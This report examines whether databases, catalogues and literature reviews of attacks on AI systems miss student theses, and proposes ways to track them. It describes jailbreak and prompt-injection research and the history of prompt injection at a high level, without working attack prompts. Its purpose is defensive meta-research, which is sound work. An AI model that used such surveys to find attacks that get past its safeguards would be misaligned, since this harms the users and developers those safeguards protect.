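For years, one person, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, compiled the best-known list of research on adversarial examples. His full list had more than 1,000 papers in November 2019, when he last updated a reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018), and 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025.

A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo now continues Carlini's list. According to the university's *New pages*, the group collects papers from arXiv every week and picks the relevant ones with a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. The group trained it on Carlini's 13,697 entries. The classifier gives a word more weight if a paper uses it often and few other papers do, then combines the weights into a score from 0% to 100%. The group lists every paper that scores at least 40%. That came to 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1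 September 2026, or about 56 a week.

In a test on papers kept out of the training data, the classifier ranked a relevant paper above an irrelevant one 99.8% of the time. This doesn't show how many relevant papers score below the 40% cutoff. The test also measures how well the classifier reproduces Carlini's list, which was about adversarial examples, and jailbreak papers can use quite different words. In August 2026 a paper on firewalls for web applications scored 73%, while an audit of jailbreak defences scored 59%. Some jailbreak papers on arXiv may therefore fall below the cutoff.

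A thesis on arXiv has the same chance of being listed as any other paper there. The weekly harvest will never find one that exists only in a university repository. The group invites readers to point out papers it has missed, but doesn't say whether it would add one from outside arXiv. The RedTWIZ preprint dates from October 2025, so it could be on the list. Soares's and Paulo's theses on the same project could be on it only if they had also posted them on arXiv.

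Lorenz (2024) keeps a similar list, inspired by Carlini's, and also takes its papers from arXiv. Lorenz was considering adding a preprint server for cryptography but didn't mention university repositories.

### Promptfoo's database

Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* contains short descriptions of weaknesses reported in research papers, most with a list of the models the researchers tested. It had 985 entries on 9 September 2026. New papers go into a queue, and a person must review and approve each one before it appears. Promptfoo describes the entries as summaries of publicly available primary research, which would include theses, but it doesn't explain how papers get into the queue or what its reviewers look for.

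The queue probably consists almost entirely of arXiv papers. All 17 entries in a sample of the queue give arXiv as their source. The sample wasn't random, though, and even with a random sample of that size, up to 16% of the queue could come from elsewhere at 95% confidence.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* used 932 arXiv papers from the database, which gives a tighter limit. If Promptfoo has kept them all, at most 53 of the 985 entries (5%) can come from other sources, and some of those could be theses.

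### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Of the tracking systems that cover more than papers, ATLAS is the most open to academic work. According to MITRE's *ATLAS*, the catalogue draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams, and "the state of the possible from academic research".

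Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded techniques by the evidence for them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system or in a red-team exercise, where friendly experts play the attacker. It is "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

A thesis could support labeling a technique "feasible," and a few could support labeling one "demonstrated." The RedTWIZ team's competition, for example, was very close to a red-team exercise.

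The grades also make academic findings easier to ignore. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. A busy team that filters for techniques attackers have already used won't see those known only from research.

A bigger obstacle is that ATLAS catalogues types of attack, not individual studies. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 narrower sub-techniques. A thesis that tries a known jailbreak on a new model would at most be added as a reference under an existing technique. MITRE tells contributors to ATT&CK, the older catalogue that ATLAS is modelled on, that it won't create a new technique for an example that an existing one covers. ATLAS probably has a similar policy.

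A thesis with a new method has a better chance of being picked up. Cunningham and Dotter report that a collaboration with industry helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, that outsiders can now propose entries more easily, and that ATLAS has moved to monthly updates. But the 16 partners they thank are banks, security firms and other companies, not universities. It is even harder for a student to get work into the ATLAS case studies, since MITRE (2024) based that year's new ones on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises.

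ATLAS also includes a technique in which attackers search for research that the victim's employees have published. The entry in a 2024 copy of ATLAS kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists journals, conference proceedings, preprint servers and technical blogs as places to look. It doesn't list theses, although a student who writes one at a company may well describe that company's systems.

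### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database has the clearest rules, and they keep nearly all theses out of its main collection. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Editors must be able to identify a specific event and who or what it affected. They normally exclude security demonstrations that harm nobody and errors confined to tests.

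The database has a separate category, "issue", for harm that has yet to occur. One of the guide's examples is a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. A thesis such as Johnson's, on role-play jailbreaks, could enter the database as a report on an issue, but not as an incident.

A thesis could also be evidence for a real incident. If a student tested a shop's chatbot and it revealed another customer's address, the shop would have disclosed private data, so editors could record an incident and attach the thesis as a source. For the main source, Atherton and McGregor prefer official documents such as court filings, then independent reports, then specialised or local sources with facts unavailable elsewhere, and lastly first-hand social media posts. The thesis would probably fit best among the specialised sources.

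### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit, accepts failures that haven't harmed anyone. AVID's *Database* sorts its reports into four types, including "issues", which need only one or a few examples, and "measurements", which need data and a metric. Soares's success rates against Amazon's Nova Pro seem to qualify as a measurement.

AVID's rules therefore allow theses, but its choice of sources is a barrier to including them. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, many of the 277 reports added in a recent relaunch were CVEs, the numbered public records of software flaws. Others were results from automated tools that test models for weaknesses, or failures reported by companies such as the security firm Wiz. Majumdar doesn't list any search of the academic literature.

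AVID's 2026 reports begin with 58 CVEs, then 66 jailbreaks and prompt injections, then 51 test results for one Chinese model. None of these 175 titles refers to a thesis, though the reports' references might.

Academic attacks can still get into AVID indirectly. One of the testing tools, garak, includes attacks that researchers first described in papers. If its developers added an attack from a student's thesis, AVID could record the results without mentioning the student.

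AVID now has software that drafts a report from a single web address, so in principle anyone could give it a thesis's repository page and submit the result.

### The OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The latest edition came out in early August 2026, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026).

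Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement, but the 2026 edition also used records of real incidents. Invicti, which sells security testing, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, another security company, the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI.

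A student's findings could enter the incident data only if one of those databases had already recorded them. They could also influence the vote if practitioners had read the thesis, but readers couldn't tell that from the list. The document might also cite a thesis in its explanations of the ten risks, but nobody appears to have checked whether it does.

### Forums, code-hosting sites and public bodies

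Other monitors watch the places where people share attacks informally. They search forums, chat servers and social media for jailbreak prompts, arguments about which models those prompts still work on, and advertisements for criminal tools. They search code-hosting sites such as GitHub for attack tools, collections of prompts, and code that demonstrates a weakness. Companies that do this seldom publish their full methods, so it is hard to tell whether they also collect academic documents.

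Threat monitors can pick up a student's work without picking up the thesis. If a student puts the code for an attack on GitHub, a monitor may find it, but the code alone won't show how well the attack performed or which versions failed. Theses also use material from forums. Faith's thesis, for example, used existing jailbreak prompts, and a monitor could have collected prompts like these without reading any student's work.

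No public body is known to search theses routinely for attacks on AI. Intelligence or cybersecurity agencies may do so without announcing it. CIRCL is a public body that follows AI threats, but its copy of ATLAS is repackaged from MITRE's work rather than based on its own search.

Monitors do use other grey literature. AVID takes reports from companies, and the AI Incident Database accepts social media posts.

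Students could report their findings themselves, but not every system would accept them. Anyone can submit to MITRE's incident-sharing service, but it covers incidents in AI systems already in use. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* compares twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and finds that their scopes vary widely. MIT's alternative, FLARE-AI, accepts flaws and vulnerabilities as well as incidents, so a student could use it without having to show that anyone was harmed.

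### Are monitors right to leave theses out?

| System | What it collects | Could a thesis get in? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda University's list | arXiv papers | Only if posted on arXiv | The harvest covers nothing else |
| Promptfoo's database | Security research | Yes, in principle | Nearly all known entries come from arXiv |
| MITRE ATLAS | Types of attack, with case studies | Yes, as evidence for a technique | Tests of known attacks add no new technique |
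| AI Incident Database | Harm and near harm | Usually only as an "issue" | Most theses describe no real event |
| AVID | Failures of AI systems | Yes | Its reports come from CVEs, testing tools and companies |
| OWASP Top 10 | Practitioners' votes and incident records | Only indirectly | The incidents come from other databases |
| Monitors of forums and code | Prompts, tools and code | The code might, without the thesis | They look where people share attacks informally |

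The people who run these systems could reasonably answer that they track what attackers do, not what students write. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) supports this approach. It defines incidents by their real-world effects, because people use the reports to keep past harms from recurring or to estimate risks for insurance. An insurer would learn very little from a thesis whose attacks all ran on the student's own computer.

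This is a good defence of the AI Incident Database, but it doesn't apply to Waseda's list or Promptfoo's database, which exist to collect research. It only partly defends ATLAS and AVID, because both accept weaknesses that no attacker has used.

OWASP's new edition also shows that incident records can be misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, yet practitioners ranked it first. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to block it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

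Vulnerability databases may also be a poor place to look for prompt injection, because many of their records concern ordinary software flaws. Only two of the first 58 CVEs in AVID's 2026 list mention prompt injection in their titles. Whichever explanation is right, a monitor that relies on incident reports can badly underestimate an attack that researchers and practitioners already take seriously.

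Monitors that ignore theses probably lose little early warning. All three theses in the sample with a clearly new method came from projects that also produced a preprint, so a monitor that covers arXiv could have found those projects there.

Users of these databases may miss more when they want to know whether an old attack still works. A typical entry in Promptfoo's database lists the models the researchers originally tested, which developers soon replace. A student may later try the same attack on a newer model or in another language, as in *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks*. If the new results appear only in a thesis, Promptfoo's users will probably see only the original ones.

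## Does leaving out theses change what a review concludes?

Leaving theses out of a review of attacks on AI probably changes few of its conclusions. Nobody appears to have tested this by adding theses to a finished review and comparing the results. Medical researchers have run similar tests, removing one kind of study from a finished review and recalculating the answer.

### What medical reviews lose

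Many medical reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one weighted average. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* (Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues, 2017) examined 129 meta-analyses on children's health, which together contained 780 studies. The meta-analyses came from Cochrane, an international network that reviews the evidence on medical treatments.

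Only 15 of the 780 studies (1.9%) were dissertations, and these came from nine reviews. Hartling and colleagues recalculated the nine reviews' averages without them. Eight averages changed by no more than 10%, which Hartling and colleagues define as negligible or small. The exception was a review about placing maltreated children with relatives, where five of the ten studies were dissertations. Without those five, the estimated effect shrank by 21% and was no longer statistically significant. Removing them also cut the number of participants by 36%, which made the result much less precise.

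Dissertations were rare partly because few reviewers looked for them. Reviewers mentioned searching for dissertations in only 28 of the 129 reviews, and nine of those 28 (32%) included at least one. Reviewers of developmental, psychosocial and learning problems looked most often, and dissertations made up 7.6% of the studies in their reviews.

Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, brought together seven projects of this kind, covering 187 meta-analyses. Two of the largest were by McAuley and colleagues (2000) and Egger and colleagues (2003). In the table, a "large" change is more than 20%.

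| Researchers | What they removed | Meta-analyses affected | How the averages changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartling and colleagues | Dissertations | 9 of 129 | Large change in 1 |
| Hartling and colleagues | Unpublished studies | 8 of 129 | Large change in 3; no studies left in 1 |
| Hartling and colleagues | Studies not in English | 15 of 129 | Large change in 2; no studies left in 2 |
| McAuley and colleagues | Grey literature | 41 | Change of 10% or more in 14 |
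| Egger and colleagues | Grey literature | 60 | Change of less than 5% in 72% |

McAuley's and Egger's figures cover all grey literature, including conference abstracts, so leaving out theses alone must usually have a smaller effect. Schmucker and colleagues concluded that leaving out grey and unpublished studies exaggerates the benefits of treatment in only a minority of reviews.

A review of Chinese medicinal herbs for influenza was one of those left with no studies, because neither of its two studies was in English. A review of jailbreaks that work on Chinese models could also lose much of its evidence if it left out studies that aren't in English.

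Leaving dissertations out of a medical review may matter little because most of their results also come out as papers. *Systematic reviews of epidemiology in diabetes* describes a search that found 51 dissertations. The research in 92% of them seemed to have appeared in journals that the main medical databases index, so a reviewer who ignored all 51 would have missed the results of about four.

These studies are a limited guide to theses on AI for two reasons. Hartling and colleagues identified dissertations mainly by the letters "PhD" in the reference, so their results provide almost no evidence about master's theses. They also point out that removing a study someone found may not have the same effect as adding one nobody could find. The dissertations that reviewers missed could differ from the ones they found.

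### What software engineers gained from grey literature

Reviews in software engineering, which is closer to AI security than medicine is, have gained a lot from grey literature, but very little of that gain came from theses. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) examined nine multivocal reviews that included 384 grey sources in total. In a review about designing Android apps, 38 of the 42 guidelines came from grey literature. Another review listed 24 types of risk for companies that combine software development with operations, of which nine appeared only in grey literature and eight only in academic papers.

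One of the nine reviews is quite similar to a catalogue of attacks. It collected "test smells", which are signs of a badly designed software test. Of the 81 sources that introduced new names or types of smell, 72 were grey, including blog posts and talks by people who write tests for a living. Without the grey sources, the catalogue would have been much shorter.

Kamei and colleagues also classified what the grey sources contributed. Seven of about 326 contributions (2%) came from theses: three explanations, two classifications and two reports of experience. Practitioners, consultants, companies and toolmakers wrote almost three-quarters of the grey sources. The one review whose grey sources all came from academics gained nothing from them that the published papers lacked. That review was about whether software research is relevant to industry. Academics probably express the same opinions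 on that subject in papers and elsewhere, so the review is weak evidence about experiments in theses.

In their larger survey of 446 reviews, Kamei and colleagues found that 126 included grey literature, and theses were among the three most common types. But 31 of the 126 used none of it to answer their research questions.

*Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* gives the example of a review of when to automate software testing. The reviewers grouped the relevant factors into 15 categories and would have missed two of them without grey literature. But they found no controlled experiments in the grey sources and could not generally replicate the results. By contrast, most of the theses on attacking AI in the sample above report experiments.

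### Averages and lists of attacks

Leaving one study out of a meta-analysis usually changes the average little. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that the median meta-analysis contains 21 studies. If all 21 count equally and one reports an effect twice as large as each of the others, leaving that one out lowers the average by about 4.5%, which Hartling and colleagues would call negligible. With only three studies, leaving it out lowers the average by 25%. The median meta-analysis in Hartling's sample had three studies, so it is quite reassuring that dissertations made so little difference there.

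A review that leaves out a single study can miss the most important one. In one review of a family therapy, the largest and most rigorous experiment had not appeared in any peer-reviewed journal or book, according to *Searching for studies*, a guide for people who write reviews of social programmes.

A catalogue of attacks is more sensitive to omissions, because it records whether an attack exists. If only one thesis describes an attack and the reviewers miss that thesis, the catalogue will lack that attack, however many other works they have read. The same applies to a claim that a defence has withstood every known attack, since one thesis with a successful attack would refute it.

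A review is much less likely to miss an attack described in a thesis if other people have described it too. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers find 5% of relevant theses and 80% of relevant papers. They will miss an attack described only in one thesis 95% of the time. If one paper also describes it, they will miss it 19% of the time (0.95 × 0.2), and if two papers do, 3.8%. These figures assume that finding one work doesn't affect the chance of finding another. In practice, if all the works use the same unusual name for the attack, one poorly chosen search could miss them all.

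So theses matter most for attacks that nobody else has published. The dated cases above suggest there are few of these, because the theses with a clearly new method came from projects that also produced papers. Some student work isn't meant to be new. *An Exposition of Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks* (Shi, 2018), an undergraduate honours thesis at Brown University, is meant to explain existing work, as its title indicates.

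Leaving out a thesis also matters less when others discover the same attack independently. If an attack is fairly simple, someone else is likely to find and publish it within months. A review written two years later will then include the attack, though it may give the wrong date and credit the wrong person. Those months could matter a great deal to a company defending a product.

Reviews of attacks also report averages, such as a jailbreak's success rate across several models, and the medical evidence is a better guide to these. One more test of a well-studied attack will seldom change the average much. But if only two or three teams have tested an attack in Korean or on a particular model, one thesis could change the average considerably.

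### Where did prompt injection first appear?

Prompt injection is the best example of grey literature getting ahead of academic publishing, but none of the early sources was a thesis. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual account, which dates the problem to September 2022, and credits the software developer Simon Willison with the name.

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in a blog post of 12 September, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and explained why the weakness mattered to anyone building software on a language model. He was responding to examples Riley Goodside had posted on Twitter the day before.

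Others had noticed the problem in May. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May and made its report public on 22 September. On 13 May, a Twitter user called himbodhisattva asked in a tweet whether a "prompt-injection attack" was possible. Willison now credits that user with coining the term four months before he did.

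In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a December blog post from the security company NCC Group, Selvi (2022) similarly writes that Preamble's Jon Cefalu made a private report in May and that Goodside shared public examples in September. This supports Preamble's account, although Selvi may have relied on Cefalu's earlier public statements.

It is less certain that the blogs came before the first academic paper. Willison's post links to what he calls a "very recent academic paper" on the problem, Preamble's own arXiv preprint. He added to the post after 12 September, so the link doesn't prove that the preprint came first, but the two must have appeared at about the same time. The blog posts clearly came before *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which was posted as a preprint in November. That paper is an early study of prompt injection from a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading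 machine-learning conference.

A reviewer in October 2022 who accepted only peer-reviewed papers would therefore probably have missed prompt injection. One who also accepted preprints could have found it through Preamble's paper, without reading any blogs. By the end of the year this difference had mostly disappeared, except that a review based on academic papers could still leave the May tweet out of the attack's history. Brodt and colleagues leave it out when they credit Willison with the term.

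People also read the blog posts. The news site Ars Technica quoted Willison within four days, and the AI Incident Database filed his post alongside press reports. On 23 September, Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier (2022), *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems*, a post on a widely read security blog. By contrast, the repository record for Faith's thesis showed 13 views. If prompt injection had first been publicly described in a thesis, it might have gone unnoticed until someone else posted the same idea on Twitter.

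The episode is a good reason to include blogs and preprints in reviews of attacks. It also shows how quickly people can arrive at the same idea, since Preamble's report was still private when the May tweet appeared and the two were probably independent.

### How reliable are theses?

Most reviewers who avoid grey literature don't explain why, but those who do usually cite poor quality. Kamei and colleagues surveyed 446 software-engineering reviews and found only 28 that explained why they avoided it, 23 of which mentioned poor quality. Of the 126 reviews that used grey literature, only seven applied specific quality criteria to it.

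Theses go through more checks than most grey literature. *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* notes that several examiners often read a master's or doctoral thesis, and suggests that this often amounts to a kind of peer review. The chapter contrasts anonymous reviewers, who have no connection with the authors, with colleagues who check a company's technical report. A thesis falls somewhere between the two, because the supervisor knows the student well and may have helped design the experiments.

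Undergraduate work gets less scrutiny. *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Campbell and Lasselle, 2024) is a final project on defences against adversarial examples from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the United States. Its cover lists one adviser and carries a notice that the university puts such reports online "without editorial or peer review". Shi's thesis at Brown had an adviser and one other reader. Shi also thanks Carlini and another researcher, Anish Athalye, for explaining some of their papers, so a student can get expert help that isn't apparent from the formal examination.

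No one seems to have compared the quality of theses and papers on attacking AI. Hartling and colleagues suggest that dissertations may overestimate the effects of treatment, but they base this on a single review about children placed with relatives.

How much a thesis's quality matters depends on what the reviewer wants from it. If a student claims that an attack works, another researcher can run it again, provided the code and the model are still available. One successful repetition shows that the attack can work, even if the student was careless about statistics. A success rate needs more care, because it depends on how many prompts the student tried, which version of the model answered them and who decided what counted as a success.

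### What happens to negative results?

Theses may be especially useful for finding experiments that failed. A student has to submit something to get a degree, even if the main idea didn't work, while a researcher can leave a disappointing result unpublished. *Retrieving and mining professional experience of software practice from grey literature* (2020) similarly argues that software-engineering journals and conferences are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and that grey literature in general can help make up for this.

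The claim that leaving out theses changes a review's conclusions rests on argument rather than measurement, but medicine provides some support. According to Schmucker and colleagues, McAuley's team found that published trials reported larger benefits than grey-literature trials, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.15. Egger's team found a smaller ratio of 1.07, which could have been due to chance. But when Hart and colleagues (2012) added unpublished data from the US drug regulator to 41 meta-analyses of how well drugs worked, the estimated benefit fell in 46% of them and rose in another 46%.

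If attack research has a similar bias, a review based on papers will overestimate how often attacks work, and perhaps how well defences hold up. Vested interests could make defences look even stronger. Hartling and colleagues advise reviewers to seek unpublished data when a drug's manufacturer has been heavily involved in the published studies. In AI, the company that builds a defence is often the first to test it, and a student testing the same defence has less reason to want it to succeed.

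Johnson's and Soares's theses, described earlier, both report failures of this kind. Two examples can't show how common such results are in theses. Students can also avoid reporting failure by writing mainly about the parts that worked, or a supervisor can steer a struggling project towards an easier question.

Weak experiments also do the most damage when their results are negative. When an attack fails in a thesis, a reader can't easily tell whether the model resisted it or the student made a mistake in the code. Before using such a result, a reviewer should check whether the student first reproduced the attack on a model where it was known to work.

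### Has anyone overlooked an attack in a thesis?

The most convincing evidence would be a thesis that described an attack before another team reported it as new. Nobody appears to have documented such a case for jailbreaks, prompt injection or adversarial examples.

This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. To notice it, someone would have to read both the later paper and the earlier thesis, and reviewers rarely look for theses. The student could complain, but may have left research by then or never have seen the paper. It would also be hard to prove, because two attacks can share an idea but differ in details, and the university's record may not show when the thesis became public.

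The May 2022 tweet is the nearest known parallel. Brodt and colleagues still credited Willison with the term in 2026, although Willison credits the tweet. Xu's thesis came closest of those in the sample, but Xu's preprint on Clip followed within weeks, so other researchers had little time to report the technique as theirs.

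## How could theses and national repositories be tracked?

A small team could track theses on attacking AI using mostly free tools. Open services already collect many of the records, but they are much worse at showing which theses are relevant and when each became public, so people would still have to do part of the work. The closest existing model is the weekly arXiv list from Waseda University. The same group keeps a second weekly list on the security of robots, drones and self-driving cars, so its approach works for more than one subject. A thesis tracker would need new sources, such as university archives, which are less uniform than arXiv.

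### From archive to list entry

| Step | Free services that help | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose archives | BASE and OpenAIRE | Both lack some universities |
| Harvest records | OpenAlex and the universities' own servers | They provide almost nothing from CNKI |
| Search in several languages | National portals, such as Brazil's and Turkey's | One query rarely works everywhere |
| Match theses to preprints | OpenAlex | It can miss pairs with different titles |
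| Screen abstracts | Open-weight language models | They can reject many relevant works |
| Have a person check | None | Someone has to pay for the time |
| Record the first appearance | arXiv, for preprints | Many universities show no release date |

The team should publish the list of archives it searches, so that users know what the tracker can't contain. National portals that include master's theses are the best place to start.

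Universities' deposit rules will affect how many theses a tracker finds. According to Utrecht University's *Student theses*, master's theses become public only if the student agrees, and bachelor's theses never do. Under the University of Michigan-Dearborn's *Thesis Release and Embargo Procedures*, master's theses normally become public when the student receives the degree. If a tracker found more attack theses at Dearborn than at Utrecht, the difference might come from these rules and not from the amount of research.

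The harvester should copy the records of all computing theses, not only those with "jailbreak" in the title. The team can then search its own copy in each language and repeat the search when the vocabulary changes. Few people would have thought to search for "prompt injection" before 2022, for example. The team should also keep old records, since Utrecht makes master's theses available for only fifteen years.

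Records without an abstract need separate treatment. Ewald et al. (2022) found that 30% of the references that were in the databases but missed by searches had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that searches found. If a thesis record has no abstract, someone may have to open the file to see what the thesis is about.

Matching by title and author would probably miss the link between Soares's thesis and the RedTWIZ preprint, but comparing abstracts should connect Xu's thesis to the Clip preprint. The software could suggest matches using either method for a person to accept or reject. It must allow one thesis to match several papers, and several theses to match one paper.

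For each thesis, the tracker should store several dates: the one on the title page, the day the harvester first found the record, the day it could first download the file, and the date of any preprint. If a weekly harvest finds no record on 5 June but finds one on 12 June, the record appeared between those dates. That is more precise than a title page that gives only a month. But for theses already online when the tracker starts, the first harvest shows only that they had appeared by that date.

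A repository can release a thesis file long after it publishes the record. Delft's page for Simion's *Beyond CVEs*, a master's thesis on how people report flaws in open-source software, lists an embargo on the file that expired on 31 July 2025. Xu's record at Delft lists no embargo, which suggests there wasn't one and slightly strengthens the case that Clip appeared there before the preprint.

### Can language models screen the abstracts?

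A keyword search may return few enough records for one person to read. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an average of 89 seconds for a person to screen a paper. At that rate, screening 500 records would take about 12 hours. Screening all of 20,000 computing theses, including those a keyword search would miss because they use unexpected words, would take nearly 500 hours.

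Cost isn't the main obstacle to using a language model for this. The most expensive model that Huotala and colleagues tested cost roughly four cents per paper, or about $800 for 20,000.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Huotala and colleagues gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the titles and abstracts of a sample of papers from 24 software-engineering reviews, along with each review's criteria. On average, the models missed 59% of the relevant papers, while seven older models missed 49%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share of relevant papers among those it selected, at 75%, but it missed 62% of the relevant papers in the sample.

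Results varied more between reviews than between models. In tests on the full collection of 34,528 papers, nine models together missed 18% of the relevant papers in one review and 85% in another. Rewriting unclear criteria helped only slightly. Stronger models have come out since the study, but the lack of progress between the two generations it covered is a good reason to test the new ones before relying on them.

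Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, got much better results by having several open-weight models vote and keeping any record that received at least a few votes. On their test set, this method found every relevant record and cut the human work by about 90%. Only 27.5% of the records it selected were relevant, but people could discard the rest.

That test set contained at most 52 relevant records, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Zabaleta and Lin then ran the method on another 40,981 records. It selected 4,165, and people confirmed that 1,767 of those were relevant. People also checked 500 randomly chosen rejects and found two relevant records. If the other rejects were similar, the method found about 92% of the relevant records and missed about 147. Because the sample contained only two misses, the true percentage could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

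The low threshold probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, though their subjects and criteria also differed. Instructions also affect performance. When Zabaleta and Lin told models to consider explicit reasons for including and excluding a paper, a score that favours recall rose by 28.8%.

A tracker should not choose its model by overall accuracy. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) describes a model that rejected all 4,496 papers it classified for a medical review. It was 96% accurate but missed all 172 relevant papers. In a software-engineering review of 9,695 articles, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones. Madeyski and colleagues prefer a score in which a missed paper counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and the model that did best on it missed only 5.8%. Attack theses will be rare among computing theses, so a tracker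 that relies on accuracy is especially likely to miss them.

Madeyski and colleagues also recommend having a person review papers that a model can't classify. Sending only the papers for which the model reports low confidence would be risky, because *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that models' confidence scores poorly matched how often the models were right.

Training a model to screen titles and abstracts may help. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. It scored 81% higher than the same model without the training. A new tracker wouldn't have thousands of rated theses, but it could start with arXiv papers, as Waseda did, and add theses as people checked them.

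People should read everything the model selects and a random sample of what it rejects. The sample must be fairly large. The study *When to stop reviewing* warns that estimates from small samples are imprecise. If a person checked 100 of 10,000 rejected theses and found none relevant, about 300 of the rest could still be relevant.

A person should also record what each thesis found, because a model could easily miss the failed experiments that make theses useful. In Zabaleta and Lin's tests, models identified the publication year with 97% accuracy, but the strongest ones recovered only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that people had recorded.

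### Estimating what two searches both missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. For example, they catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish.

The same reasoning works for two people who search independently for theses. Suppose the first person finds n1 theses, the second finds n2, and m theses are on both lists. A formula that D. G. Chapman published in 1951 estimates the total number, N:

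N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In an invented example, the searches find 60 and 40 theses, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 61 × 41/21 − 1, or about 118. Together the searches found 80 different theses (60 + 40 − 20), so they missed about 38. The first search's recall is about 51% (60 out of 118), and the second's is about 34%.

These figures are very uncertain. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, give the variance as (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m)/((m + 1)²(m + 2)). For the invented example, the 95% range is about 90 to 146 theses in total, so between 10 and 66 are unseen. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show that Chapman's formula often underestimates. When both people try to find everything, Webster and Kemp estimate the number unseen as (n1 − m + 1)(n2 − m + 1)/m, which gives about 43 instead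 of 38.

A real case has very similar numbers. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, compared two 2007 reviews of methods for finding communities in networks. The reviews cited 43 and 55 relevant papers, with 20 in common. A simpler version of the formula gave an estimated total of about 118, and a much longer review from 2010 listed 112 papers from the same period. The close match is encouraging, but the comparison wasn't fully independent because Fortunato wrote the 2010 review and co-wrote one of the 2007 reviews.

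Medical researchers use the method to check their searches. Spoor and colleagues searched one journal for clinical trials, once through a database and once by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that the searches together had missed only two.

Other searches did worse. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, found 1,246 potentially relevant articles on managing osteoporosis and estimated that 1,838 existed. Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles*, included 38 articles in a review and estimated that 48 existed, with a 95% range of 39 to 131, so the review may have included anywhere from less than a third to nearly all of the relevant articles.

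With more than two searches, researchers also have to choose a statistical model, and the choice can greatly change the estimated number of missing articles. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 and another 127.

Overlap between indexes is a more serious problem for theses. BASE, OpenAIRE, CORE and OpenAlex all harvest university repositories, so they will often contain the same well-described records. If this raised the overlap in the invented example from 20 theses to 30, the estimated total would fall from 118 to 80, with only about 10 of those unseen. The searches would look more thorough only because they shared a source. Webster and Kemp therefore treat the result as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others.

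The error can also go the other way. If one person searched only for Chinese theses and the other only for Portuguese ones, their results would not overlap, and the formula would give an absurd total of 2,500. Both searches have to be able to find the same theses, preferably by different methods. For instance, one person could harvest repository records while the other followed citations to well-known attack papers and wrote to supervisors.

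Even then, the estimate leaves out theses that neither search could reach, such as one that a university never put online or one in a CNKI series that neither person can access. If there were 100 such theses, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 118. A third index won't help if it can't reach them either.

### Would a public list help attackers?

A tracker would help both defenders and attackers find attacks. The risk depends partly on how much the team publishes.

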